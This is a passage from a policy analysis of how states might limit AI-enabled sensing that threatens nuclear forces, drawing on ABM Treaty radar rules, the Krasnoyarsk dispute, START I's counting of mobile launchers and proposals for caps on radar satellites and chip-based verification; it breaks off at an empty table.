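The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe proposed in 2023 that two properties of a technology help determine whether states can agree to limit it. Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, which determines how closely they have to look. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When integration is high, inspectors are likely to see secrets unrelated to the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons.

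| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects: long-range missiles since about 1970 | Limited inspections or none: warships, combat aircraft |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Intrusive inspections: uranium enrichment | "Dead zone": cyber weapons, drones, anti-satellite weapons |

A technology can become easier to limit over time, as long-range missiles did. Talks on a freeze failed in 1964, largely because the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. The United States wanted inspections to tell the two uses apart, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s, missiles were in silos while the larger space rockets still stood on open launch pads, and the two sides agreed on limits without inspections.

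Satellites became harder to limit as their uses multiplied. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The Soviet side often asked to count the US Space Shuttle as an anti-satellite weapon. The CIA worried that a civilian Soviet space station could be a cover for military research, including research on how to find submarines.

Military and civilian uses of AI-enabled sensing are hard to tell apart. The same satellite or microphone can serve a scientist and a targeting officer, development is much the same for both uses, and a software update can convert one to the other within hours. The technology is also spreading through armed forces and civilian industry, and copying the software costs almost nothing. Vaynman and Volpe expect limits on military AI to fail for these reasons. Limits on sensors are more promising than limits on software, because the size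 and orbit of a radar satellite, or the spacing of a seabed array, gives some indication of what it can track.

The theory is only a partial guide to the restraint pledge. Vaynman and Volpe excluded technologies that only support weapons, which would presumably rule out most sensing. They also compared military uses with civilian ones, whereas the pledge has to distinguish between two military uses. A naval sonar may look nothing like an oceanographer's without showing which submarines it is meant to find. Where limits on a technology seem unworkable, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting behaviour instead, but note that others can then respond only after the damage is done. That would be too late after a disarming strike, so the rule has to cover behaviour well before an attack.

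### How a conventional war could threaten nuclear forces

*Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) examines how a conventional war could turn nuclear when command systems and satellites serve both nuclear and conventional forces. Non-nuclear weapons can increasingly threaten these systems, even those far from the fighting.

Suppose the United States attacks a Russian early-warning radar because the radar also tracks American satellites and could help Russia shoot them down. Russia loses some of its ability to detect incoming missiles and may think a strike on its nuclear forces is next. It could get the same impression if the United States hunts Russian attack submarines, or if an American pilot mistakes a nuclear-armed bomber for a conventional one. Russia might then send its mobile missiles into the field to protect them, which the United States could take for preparations to fire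 them.

American leaders could make similar mistakes. If China attacked US early-warning satellites to help its conventional missiles get past regional defences, Washington might conclude that a nuclear attack was coming. It might also fear losing the sensors it needed to find China's mobile missiles, and feel pressure to attack the missiles while it still could. Acton calls this period the damage-limitation window. A leading state that had really given up damage limitation would not feel this pressure, so the pledge could make its own leaders less hasty in a crisis.

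Acton, Li and Zhao add that few people in Russia or China regard accidental escalation as a serious risk. The three researchers think this attitude makes such escalation more likely, because leaders who dismiss the danger take fewer precautions and more readily interpret an ambiguous event as a deliberate threat. Their argument is based mainly on scenarios, but two wars in 2025 provided some evidence.

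On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked several Russian bomber bases with drones it had smuggled in by lorry. Ukraine said it hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that it hit about 20 and destroyed about 10. Ukraine had a strong conventional reason for the attack, because Russia was using these bombers to fire cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities. But some of them were also part of Russia's nuclear force. Russian doctrine lists attacks that would disrupt nuclear retaliation among the possible grounds for using nuclear weapons, though Russia did not use them in response.

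India's strikes on Pakistani air and missile bases the previous month are less clear. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association wrote that India attacked infrastructure related to nuclear weapons, and implied that it used autonomous weapons with AI-enabled targeting, but gave no evidence for either claim. India's air force denied hitting Kirana Hills, a suspected weapons storage site near one of the bases. The International Atomic Energy Agency reported no radiation release from any Pakistani nuclear facility, but that doesn't show what India struck. The public evidence doesn't establish that India meant to weaken Pakistan's deterrent, destroyed any nuclear weapons or let AI choose the targets.

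States can evidently absorb some conventional damage to nuclear-related forces without using nuclear weapons. But neither attack came close to disarming its victim. Russia still had its submarines and land-based missiles, and Ukraine had no nuclear weapons to follow up with. A state facing a rival with far better AI might be much less willing to hold back.

### The 1997 line between missile defences

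The United States and Russia once agreed in detail how to distinguish a permitted military technology from a banned one that closely resembled it. The ABM Treaty restricted defences against strategic missiles, those able to strike the other superpower's homeland. It allowed defences against shorter-range "theatre" missiles, provided that neither side made these defences able to stop strategic missiles or tested them "in an ABM mode". But the treaty didn't define a strategic missile. The superpowers had counted one submarine missile as strategic even though its range was only 1,400 km, and by the 1990s many of the theatre missiles that the United States wanted to stop had longer ranges than that.

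In talks that began in 1993, Washington proposed to restrict only interceptors with a demonstrated ability to destroy a target travelling faster than 5 km a second, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*. Modern strategic missiles reach at least 7 km a second, while a Chinese missile with a range of 3,500 km reaches about 5. Russia objected that an interceptor might be able to stop a strategic missile even if nobody had tested it against one. It also wanted to limit the interceptors' speed, numbers, locations and sensors.

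The agreements signed in September 1997 divided theatre defences by the speed of their interceptors:

- **Up to 3 km a second.** The defence was automatically legal if nobody tested it against a target that flew faster than 5 km a second or had a range of more than 3,500 km.
- **Above 3 km a second.** The same limits on test targets applied, but each state would judge for itself whether its defence complied with the ABM Treaty.
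- **Based in space.** Interceptors for theatre defence were banned.

The parties would also share information about their programmes and announce tests in advance. The text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (1997) counted a missile as an interceptor if a party had developed it as one, declared it as one, or tested it "even once" against a ballistic target, so that a state could not avoid the rules by renaming a missile.

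The 1997 agreements never took effect, mainly because of politics. President Bill Clinton planned to send them to the Senate after Russia ratified START II, a treaty to cut nuclear arsenals. The Arms Control Association's *Brief Chronology of START II* records that Russia's parliament postponed its vote in April 1999 to protest NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, and approved the treaty a year later. But under Russian law, START II could take effect only if the United States ratified the 1997 agreements, according to NTI, a nuclear security organisation. Many Republicans in Congress thought the ABM Treaty was obsolete, and the Clinton administration never submitted the agreements. The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002, and Russia declared START II void the next day.

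The speed threshold was proposed again after the treaty ended. Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi suggested in *Revamping Nuclear Arms Control* (2020) that the United States notify Russia before deploying any new type of interceptor in Europe that exceeds 3 km a second. Russia could measure the speed itself during a flight test, from a ship near the American test site in Hawaii.

A similar line for AI-enabled sensing would be harder to draw. A missile's speed is a good guide to its range, but a launcher's speed may not show whether it is nuclear or conventional. Russia's objection about untested abilities is also stronger for AI, because a model might recognise a missile submarine even if nobody has tried it on one. The United States accepted a ban on interceptors in space but refused any limits on sensors there, and a restraint pledge would need to limit those sensors.

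### Five possible lines for sensing

Péczeli (2024), in *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies*, recommends restricting the most destabilising uses of new technologies instead of trying to stop their development. States could separate restricted from permitted sensing in at least five ways.

| Dividing line | Test | Loophole | Cost to legitimate defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target type | Does anyone plan attacks on nuclear forces or assign weapons to them? | Planners can change targets quickly; some missiles have both roles | Crews must identify a target before firing |
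| Patrol area | Do hunters or sensors enter an agreed zone? | Sensors outside the zone can look in; allies may not be bound | Conventional forces can shelter in the zone |
| Persistence of tracking | How often does a state get a new position for the same vehicle? | Several operators can pool their sightings | Conventional launchers are harder to follow |
| Speed of delivery to weapons | How long after a sighting can a weapon use it? | An operator can switch off the delay | Strikes on moving targets become much harder |
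| Exercises | Do forces practise finding and attacking nuclear forces? | They can practise on similar conventional targets or in simulations | Small, unless nuclear forces are an official target |

A rule based on target type has one encouraging precedent, the international ban on blinding lasers. The ban covers weapons designed to blind people permanently but doesn't limit a laser's power. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, judge that it has succeeded so far. They also find that complete bans generally hold up better in war than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Britain and Germany at first avoided bombing each other's cities in the Second World War, but this restraint collapsed after German bombers hit central London by mistake in August 1940. A promise to sink only attack submarines could fail after a similar accident.

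Péczeli discusses an area-based rule under which states would keep their satellites at least 700 km from one another's high-altitude satellites. States know roughly where those satellites are, but a missile submarine's position is secret, so its protected zone would have to cover a whole patrol area. If that area were the South China Sea, American forces would have to stay out of waters they might need to enter to defend the Philippines, while Chinese attack submarines could take refuge there.

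Limits on persistence would protect mobile launchers well. If a state could get a new position for each vehicle only once every six hours, a launcher moving at 40 km an hour could travel 240 km between updates. By the standard formula, if each weapon destroys launchers within 4 km, an attacker would need 3,600 weapons to cover everywhere the launcher could have gone in open country, or 60 if it had to stay on one road. With updates every 24 minutes, the attacker would need only 16 weapons in open country or four on a road, not counting the launcher's movement during the missile's flight. Flood mapping could easily continue under the six-hour limit.

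The limit would have to apply to all the images a state can get, including those it buys or receives from allies, because fifteen satellites that each passed over once every six hours could together provide a position every 24 minutes. Even a limit on the total wouldn't protect a launcher that stayed in its garrison. Such a limit would also make it harder for American forces to find a DF-26 before it fired at Guam, which is probably the strongest military objection.

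Delaying the data by six hours would make each position just as out of date, without reducing the number of images. Scientists could accept that for most purposes, though rescue workers in a flood might need an exemption. Early-warning satellites could also be exempt, since they don't reveal where launchers are hidden before a launch. But the delay might be only a software setting, which a state planning a first strike could remove at the last moment.

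A ban on exercises for disarming strikes would require states to give up the least. A disarming strike has to work the first time, so forces that couldn't rehearse one would have less reason to trust their plan. States could borrow the "even once" rule from 1997 and count any unit that rehearsed such an attack as a counterforce unit from then on. But the ban would require a change in American practice, because hunting missile submarines is part of the official role of US attack submarines. Units could also maintain many of the same skills by practicing against conventional launchers.

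These rules would protect launchers better than submarines. A navy can't wait six hours for sonar data and still defend its ships, and a crew that can trail an attack submarine can probably trail a missile submarine too. A protected patrol area is the most useful of the five rules for submarines, but it would also restrict conventional operations the most.

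## Verifying restraint by watching sensors instead of software

Searching a navy's computers for submarine-hunting software would tell inspectors very little, because the navy could delete the program before the visit and restore it within minutes from a pocket-sized drive. It could also retrain a permitted model after the inspectors left. A thorough check would require reading the models, the training data and the users' instructions. No navy would show a rival all that, because it would reveal what the navy's sonar can detect and which waters it monitors.

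Large sensors are much harder to hide than software. Several countries can detect the rocket that launches a radar satellite, and laying a long seabed array takes ships. Even the best software needs sensor data, so limiting sensors also limits what the software can do. The United States and the Soviet Union used similar reasoning in 1972, when they restrained missile defence partly by restricting radars.

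### Radar limits in the ABM Treaty

Interceptor missiles are easy to store out of sight. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site* pointed out in 1985 that nobody can know how many a country has built but not deployed without visiting its factories and stores. The radars that would guide them were harder to hide. A phased-array radar steers its beam electronically, so it can follow many warheads at once. The large ones of that period were the size of office blocks and took years to build, so a country that started building them across its territory would have given its rival years of warning.

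The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) allowed each side to defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, each with a radius of 150 km. Around the capital, the radars had to be within six circular sites, each no more than 3 km across. The silo field could have two large phased-array radars and 18 smaller ones. A 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one area per side.

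Early-warning radars were harder to restrict, because both sides needed them but they could also help a missile defence by tracking incoming warheads. Article VI therefore allowed each side to deploy new ones only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". The Federation of American Scientists explains that radars placed there would not help defend the interior effectively.

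The limit on power is in a companion document, the *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972). It barred new phased-array radars whose average power in watts, multiplied by antenna area in square metres, exceeded three million. For example, a radar with a 100-square-metre antenna could emit up to 30 kilowatts on average. The limit didn't apply to radars at the permitted defence sites and test ranges, early-warning radars, or radars for tracking objects in space or checking compliance with treaties.

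Each side would verify all this with its own satellites and other remote sensors, known as national technical means. Article XII forbade interfering with the other side's sensors or deliberately hiding things from them, but it did not require either side to change its existing construction practices.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In July 1983 American analysts identified a large phased-array radar under construction at Abalakovo, north of the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984), a secret American report since declassified, placed it about 760 km from the nearest border, facing north-east across Siberia. Both the position and the direction violated the treaty's rules for early-warning radars, and photographs were enough to establish both.

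They also left little doubt about its size. The transmitting antenna was 45 metres long and 37 metres high, so the radar would have reached the limit of three million at an average power of only 1.8 kilowatts, about what a hairdryer uses. The receiving antenna was even larger.

The analysts compared the site with similar radars elsewhere and estimated that work had been going on for two to two and a half years. They expected the outside to be finished by 1986, so the United States had found the radar about halfway through its construction. The Los Angeles Times blamed the delay in finding it on cloud and the long Arctic night. Cloud still covered the receiver building in the first photograph of the site.

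Moscow replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. The photographs made this hard to believe because the antennas leaned back at 20 degrees, like those of other Soviet early-warning radars, while older Soviet satellite-tracking radars used antennas at four angles to cover the sky. In 1987 a Swedish company released a commercial satellite picture that appeared to confirm the American charge, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987).

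By then Soviet officials knew that the charge was correct. Katayev (1986) conceded in an internal Soviet note that the radar contradicted Article VI because it faced inward. The defence minister and the General Staff seem to have chosen the inland site to save money, as two former Soviet arms control experts recalled in a book that Michael Krepon draws on in *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019). A legal site in the far north, such as Norilsk, had brutal weather and no infrastructure to support construction.

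In 1985 the Soviet Union offered to stop work on the radar if the United States gave up its early-warning radars in Greenland and Britain. It let a US congressional team visit the site in 1987, and agreed in September 1989 to dismantle the radar without conditions. A month later the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that a station "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids" had openly violated the treaty, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reported.

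The episode is good evidence for rules based on a sensor's location and appearance. American officials never fully agreed on what the radar was for. Some thought it could direct a nationwide missile defence, while the photo analysts judged that it was for early warning, and the CIA reportedly considered it poorly designed for guiding interceptors. The radar was illegal whichever of these purposes it served. Under a rule that depends on purpose, such as the specimen clause's ban on tracking protected forces "in preparation for an attack", the two sides would have had to agree on what the radar was for before they could establish a violation.

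The exemption for tracking objects in space was a weakness because it gave Moscow a cover story. The time it took to settle the dispute is more worrying for a forgoing state. More than six years passed between the discovery and the admission, longer than the radar would have taken to build. The delay did the United States little harm, because the radar never operated and American missiles could have overwhelmed any defence it guided. A state that saw an illegal fleet of radar satellites going up could not safely spend six years arguing.

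Smaller equipment caused disputes even then. In the 1970s the Soviet Union tested one missile-defence radar that a crew could probably set up on a prepared site within months, and another that fitted in a container the size of a van. The treaty banned mobile components, but the two sides had never agreed on how movable a component had to be to count as mobile. When parts of these radars turned up near an electronics factory in Gomel in 1987, the United States called it illegal deployment. The Soviet Union let Americans inspect the parts and later destroyed them, while still denying any violation.

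### What outsiders could count today

Pimpale suggests a treaty could cap satellite constellations, interceptors, or the AI computing used for military research. Constellations and interceptors are visible to some extent. The table adds three kinds of equipment for hunting submarines. Its times are rough and assume the state already has a working design.

| Equipment | What outsiders can observe | Time to build | Where a state could hide it |
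|---|---|---|---|
| Radar satellites | Launches, orbits, antennas and radar pulses | 1–3 years for a fleet; weeks to launch stored satellites | Warehouses; communications satellites that can also pick up radar echoes |
| Seabed arrays | Cable-laying ships and shore stations, but rarely the microphones | 1–3 years | Scientific observatories and telecommunications cables |
| Sonar ships | Ships in dock and at sea; the pulses of active sonar | Several years, or months to convert an existing ship | Merchant or research ships that tow an array |
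| Underwater drones | Large ones in port; small ones hardly at all | Months, then quickly on a production line | Sheds, containers, other ships and the sea itself |
| Interceptors | Silos, flight tests and anything in orbit | Years for a new silo field or orbital fleet | Factories, stores and launch tubes on ships |

Radar satellites are the best candidates for a limit. Other countries can follow their orbits, photograph them from the ground or from space, and record their pulses from below. Governments also announce many of their plans in advance, but not always reliably, so counting the satellites in orbit is a safer guide than announced dates. Albon reported in August 2025 that the US Space Force planned to launch its first satellites for tracking moving ground targets within a year (*Space Force preps infrastructure, operators for target-tracking mission*), while Pimpale gives 2028 for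 the first launch of the American constellation. A similar programme for tracking aircraft is due to offer regional coverage within two years and a full constellation by 2028, according to Aviation Week's *Space Force Expects Demonstrable AMTI Capability In Two Years* (July 2026).

The United States would be giving up a capability it wants. Aviation Week's *USSF Preps First Space Surveillance Squadron Before New MTI Launches* reports that the Space Force has set up its first operational unit for tracking moving targets from space. *Space Force Chief Nominee Schiess Counts Moving Target Indication Among Top Priorities* (Wolfe, 2026) reports that the officer nominated to lead the service also wants to be able to disrupt China's military space systems, which presumably include the satellites China would use to check an American pledge. A new agreement would need something like Article XII, but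 such a provision would be hard to believe while one side was building weapons to blind the other's satellites.

Counting interceptors would take more cooperation. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2021) suggested that Russian inspectors could choose an agreed number of American launchers in Europe and look inside them. The visits were meant to show that the launchers held interceptors rather than offensive missiles, but inspectors could also count the interceptors. Carnegie also proposed that China, Russia and the United States notify one another of every space launch and missile-defence test. That would make new satellites and interceptors in orbit easier to count, although states wouldn't necessarily have to disclose what a satellite does.

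Seabed arrays are the hardest sensors in the table to monitor. A rival may notice a cable ship working for weeks in one place, but it can't photograph microphones under a kilometre of water. Sending a drone down to look for them could cause an incident.

### What a cap on radar satellites would buy

The launcher formula shows how much protection such a cap could give. Suppose each radar satellite passes over the launchers twice a day, the passes are evenly spaced, and a missile takes 15 minutes to arrive. Twelve satellites make 24 passes a day, one an hour. If the attacker fires just before the next pass, the last sighting is 75 minutes old when the weapons land. A launcher driving at 40 km an hour could have gone 50 km by then, so the attacker would have to cover the whole area within 50 km of the last sighting, using weapons that each destroy launchers within 4 km.

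| Radar satellites | Gap between passes | Weapons per launcher in open country | Weapons per launcher on one road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 60 minutes | 157 | 13 |
| 24 | 30 minutes | 57 | 8 |
| 48 | 15 minutes | 25 | 5 |
| 144 | 5 minutes | 12 | 4 |
| Continuous coverage | None | 7 | 3 |

Most of the drop comes with the first few dozen satellites. Going from 12 satellites to 48 reduces the number of weapons the attacker needs per launcher by 132, while going from 144 to continuous coverage reduces it by only five. A cap therefore has to be low to make much difference. Lieber and Press counted about 20 military and intelligence radar satellites belonging to the United States and its allies in 2017, so a cap of 12 would already have required retiring some of them.

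These are the worst cases for the attacker, because launchers spread across a large country would not all be at the end of a gap when the attack began. Averaged over the whole gap, the attacker would need about 65 weapons per launcher in open country with 12 satellites, and about nine with 144. Destroying China's 132 launchers for intercontinental missiles would therefore take roughly 8,500 weapons with 12 satellites, far more than the 1,550 deployed warheads that New START allowed. With 144 satellites it would take about 1,130, which is within that limit.

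The cap protects launchers much less if they have to stay on a single road. Attacking the whole force would then take, on average, about 990 weapons with 12 satellites and 390 with 144, and a large nuclear power could supply either number. Even with the cap, China would have to give its launchers more roads to choose from, or vehicles that can drive off-road.

Counting satellites also isn't quite enough, because one powerful satellite that images a wide strip can do the work of several weak ones. A treaty could use the 1972 formula to cap the fleet's total capacity, calculated by multiplying each satellite's power by its antenna area and adding the results. Observers could measure the antennas in photographs and use the size of the solar panels, which yield at most about 400 watts per square metre, to set an upper bound on power. The bound would be loose, because a satellite can store energy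 for a short burst, but it would reveal a large increase.

How much warning the cap gives depends on whether the leading state has already built the extra satellites when it decides to cheat. If it has to build 132 more and launches ten a month, the forgoing state has 13 months to react, about long enough to put up nets and deploy decoys. If the satellites are already in storage and each rocket carries 22, six launches are enough, and a company that launches twice a week could finish in three weeks. Stored interceptors pose the same problem. A useful cap would need inspectors at the satellite factories, or a limit on production as well as deployment.

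### What the count would miss

The leading state could buy images instead of launching satellites. *New Report Tracks Space Force Spending on Commercial Data* (Albon, 2026) reports that the US Space Force paid companies almost $124 million for data and services from space over the three years to 2025. That is small beside the cost of a military constellation, but it could grow quickly without any new launches. The cap would have to cover every radar satellite whose images the leading state could get in time to use, including those of its allies. Foreign companies and governments would then be subject to a treaty they hadn't signed. Commercial images also help the other side, because a forgoing state with few satellites could buy pictures of shipyards and launch sites, much as the public saw Krasnoyarsk in images from a Swedish company.

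A low cap on sensors also removes much of the benefit of better software for finding launchers. Suppose analysts need half an hour to find a launcher in a satellite image, and AI cuts this to a minute. With 144 satellites, the number of weapons needed in open country falls from 70 to 13. With 12 satellites it falls only from 307 to 161, because most of the delay is the wait for the next pass, which software can't shorten.

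This protection is much weaker at sea. If new software doubled the distance at which a seabed array could detect a submarine, each array would cover four times the area, and 25 permitted arrays could cover as much as 100 did before. Outside observers would see no change. The forgoing state could set a lower cap to allow for such progress, but it would have to guess how much lower.

This kind of verification could also miss small drones. Stefanick estimated that covering 10 million square kilometres would take 100,000 of them, which would be hard to build unnoticed. But a few dozen waiting outside a naval base would be easy to hide, and they might be enough to undermine the deterrent of a country with one missile submarine at sea.

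A cap on satellites, arrays and interceptors would not reduce the threat of attacks on command networks, because those attacks do not require sensors that anyone could count.

A sensor agreement also works only if the state receiving the assurance can observe the other side's sensors. Russia and China have the satellites to do so. Pakistan and North Korea would depend on commercial satellite images or a friendly power, and would have to decide whether to believe what they were shown.

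### Checking the chips instead

Verifying a pledge that covered hacking tools would require checking the computing itself. Aarne and Petrie describe a second processor, sealed with each AI chip in a tamper-resistant case, that could sign statements about what the chip had done. These statements might confirm, for example, that a data centre had trained no model above a certain size, without revealing any model or its data. A stronger version would block forbidden computations. A military data centre could stay cut off from outside networks and release only these short statements.

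The forgoing state would first have to trust the device. Aarne and Petrie recall the suspicion that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. Their remedies include using two processors, one made by each bloc, and locking the chip if their outputs differ. They also include testing a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. At that rate, inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one doctored device if there were 1,000 of them, but only about a 10 per cent chance if there were 100. Sampling therefore helps against a state that wants to train a large model in secret, since it needs many chips. It is little use against theft, because a single doctored device may be enough to extract a finished model, which the device's owner could then run on unregistered chips.

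Even with a perfect device, someone would have to specify what it should detect. Whether a computation is dangerous often depends on what somebody does with the result, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge. They doubt that a chip could easily detect whether it was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone was dropping packages or bombs. Finding trucks in a radar image takes the same arithmetic for a traffic survey as for a targeting list. It also takes far less computing than training a frontier model, so a system designed to detect large training runs would presumably miss it.

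Monitoring a whole research ecosystem, as Aarne and Petrie describe, would be needed only for unforeseen threats to nuclear deterrents. For threats that states can already foresee, such as advanced missile defence, Aarne and Petrie expect a treaty could work without special chips, and they cite the ABM Treaty as a precedent.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more hopeful about a narrower task, checking compliance with rules on training runs that need thousands of specialised chips. Baker argues that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. States have accepted a lot of exposure before. Nearly all disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the superpowers told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

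The strongest nuclear inspection systems have had no known major failures, but under an earlier one, inspectors concentrated on government-declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections. An undeclared data centre could be harder to find than an undeclared enrichment plant, because AI chips lack the rarity and radioactivity that make uranium and plutonium unusually easy to track.

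One of Baker's sample rules would halt the training of any model that reached a set level of skill at cyberattacks. This would protect command networks more than any rule on sensors could. But two models have already broken into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated company network without human help, so the rule could now mean freezing or reversing AI progress. The restraint pledge assumes that the leading state continues to develop AI.

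The devices might be better at the smaller job of checking a rule that delays radar images by six hours to protect mobile launchers. Sealed processors at the satellites' ground stations could certify that every image had waited six hours, provided that the raw data had no other way out. Aarne and Petrie note that a state could stop this kind of verification at any moment. If the certificates stopped arriving, the state relying on them would have to order its launchers out of their garrisons at once, even though the cause might be only a power cut.

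## How the pledge would affect nuclear arms control verification

The treaties that limited American and Russian nuclear missiles relied heavily on satellites to count them. A restraint pledge might cap some of the same satellites, because a state that photographs launchers often enough can also track them. The cap would need to allow enough imaging to check that nuclear limits are being kept, without letting a state build a targeting system and claim it is for verification.

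Counting a rival's launchers requires different information from targeting them. To count them, a state has to see each one occasionally at a known place, and it hardly matters if the picture is a day old, but to destroy them it has to know where they are now. The 1991 START I treaty was designed around this difference.

### Satellites that neither side may blind

Negotiators have never defined exactly which satellites and other sensors count as national technical means, because a list would reveal intelligence sources. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, says the term has included satellite images, intercepted signals, and geophysical and atmospheric measurements.

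Article IX of START I, reproduced in the State Department's *START Treaty*, kept the ABM Treaty's ban on interfering with the sensors each side used to verify the other's compliance, or hiding things from them. But it exempted "cover or concealment practices at ICBM bases and deployment areas", so the Soviet Union could keep its mobile launchers under roofs at their bases and camouflage them on patrol.

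A restraint pledge could keep both rules. A forgoing state could then hang nets over its patrol roads, which the exemption covers, but it could not jam a radar satellite, even just to protect a launcher, because that would interfere with verification. Decoys are a harder case, because one good enough to draw a warhead could also make the launcher count inaccurate. START I required training launchers to be distinguishable from real ones by satellite. The forgoing state might have to keep its decoys away from the bases where launchers are counted.

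A cap on radar satellites should count every one, including those used for verification, and be set high enough for verification needs. The ABM Treaty exempted radars used for checking treaties from its power limit, but a similar exemption today would let a state build a large tracking fleet by calling its satellites "verification satellites."

### How START I counted mobile launchers

START I required each side to base its road-mobile launchers in "restricted areas" of no more than 5 square kilometres, with at most ten launchers in each. The shelters there could not be big enough to hold more launchers than the owner had declared. Each restricted area lay inside a "deployment area" of up to 125,000 square kilometres, slightly larger than North Korea, where the launchers could move.

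Launchers were much easier to destroy in a restricted area than in a deployment area. A weapon that destroys launchers within 4 km clears about 50 square kilometres, so one weapon could destroy all ten launchers in a restricted area. An attacker that knew only that they were somewhere in the deployment area would need about 2,500 weapons to cover it. At 40 km an hour, a launcher would take about five hours to drive from the middle of a circular deployment area to its edge.

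Several rules let each side check numbers without following launchers around:

- **Displays.** Either side could ask the other to open the shelter roofs in chosen restricted areas and show the launchers to satellites. The display had to start within 12 hours and last until 18 hours after the request. One request could cover no more than 10 per cent of the road-mobile force, and each side had seven requests a year, which also had to cover bombers and missiles on trains.
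- **Factory monitoring.** Inspectors could permanently watch the plants that made missiles for mobile launchers. Each of these missiles carried a unique identifier, and neither side could have more than 250 of them that were not deployed.
- **Exercises.** A side could send its launchers out on exercise at most twice in two calendar years, for up to 30 days at a time. Inspectors could then visit a base and check that the launchers there, plus those still out, did not exceed the declared number.
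- **Notifications.** The State Department's *Notification Protocol* required the parties to report changes in their forces, with the coordinates of the bases and deployment areas affected.

These rules would have been dangerous in a crisis, because a display could hold launchers still for at least six hours in a place the enemy had chosen. START I therefore allowed "operational dispersals", with no limit on their number, their length or the forces involved. A side that declared one could suspend inspections, displays and most notifications until it was over. Afterwards, the other side could make up to two extra requests for displays.

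START I's rules for mobile launchers depended on nobody being able to follow a launcher once it had left its restricted area. With enough radar satellites, a state could record the launchers as they drove out and keep updating their positions, so the size of the deployment area would protect them very little. The attacker would even have known where to look from the treaty itself. A pledge that limited tracking would restore the condition that these rules depended on.

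Such a limit need not prevent counting. If each radar satellite passes over a base twice a day and the passes are evenly spaced, two satellites would photograph a six-hour display at least once, and 12 would photograph it about six times. A real fleet would need some spare capacity, because bases are scattered and a satellite can't photograph them all in one pass. But it would still be far smaller than the 144 satellites that made an attack on all of China's launchers feasible in the earlier example of a cap on sensors.

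### Counting submarines without following them

START I counted a submarine's launch tubes from the day the submarine was launched until the owner eliminated the tubes under agreed procedures. The treaty treated each tube as containing a missile and assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads.

To keep missile submarines visible, the treaty banned underground facilities they could enter and allowed no more than two of them in dry dock near each base. Inspectors could also check that a missile carried no more warheads than its type was allowed. These measures did not depend on where submarines patrolled.

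A pledge to stop trailing missile submarines, or to keep seabed sensors out of their patrol areas, would therefore barely weaken nuclear verification. A navy might object for other reasons, but it couldn't reasonably say that it needed to find the submarines at sea to count them.

### Verification since New START

New START had a lighter verification system than START I. It allowed 18 inspections a year and required data exchanges every six months and regular notifications. This system stopped working long before the treaty expired. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the United States responded by withholding its own data and notifications and refusing inspections.

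The US government nevertheless judged in January 2025, "with high confidence", that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits. Morić and Korda take this as evidence that remote monitoring can detect large violations without inspectors or cooperation. The evidence is fairly good for launchers but weaker for warheads, because a state can add warheads to existing missiles with much less visible work.

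Warheads are now the more urgent problem. The Cipher Brief's *After New START* reports that in February 2026, just before the treaty expired, Charles Richard, a former head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate that the United States should start loading stored warheads onto land-based missiles and reopen four launch tubes on each Trident submarine. At the same hearing, Rose Gottemoeller called for a limit on all Russian and American warheads, including stored ones, which would require much more intrusive checks than counting launchers. She also opposed three-way negotiations and suggested that talks with China begin with hotlines and other ways to reduce risk.

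Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of a "handshake deal" to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. Those months produced no agreement. In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026) reported that Washington had declined a dialogue under current conditions. In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

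*Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article in the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen in November 2026 and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks. Such a general agreement doesn't restore inspections or data exchanges, or replace New START's rule against interfering with satellites, which expired with the treaty. The United States and Russia now depend more on their own satellites, so this is a bad time to ask either to accept a cap on them.

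### Cooperative technical means

Morić and Korda propose replacing inspectors with what they call cooperative technical means. Each state would actively help the other side's sensors observe it, rather than only avoid obstructing them, as under national technical means. Both sides would also keep to New START's limits and resume exchanging data.

The agreement could be informal. SALT II, signed in 1979, never took effect, yet both superpowers observed it until 1986 and checked each other's compliance largely by satellite. Morić and Korda hope that an informal arrangement might also attract China, France, the UK, India and Pakistan. The first two columns of the table below summarise their plan, and the last is an assessment of how each step might help an attacker.

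| What satellites would check | How the host would help | What an attacker might gain |
|---|---|---|
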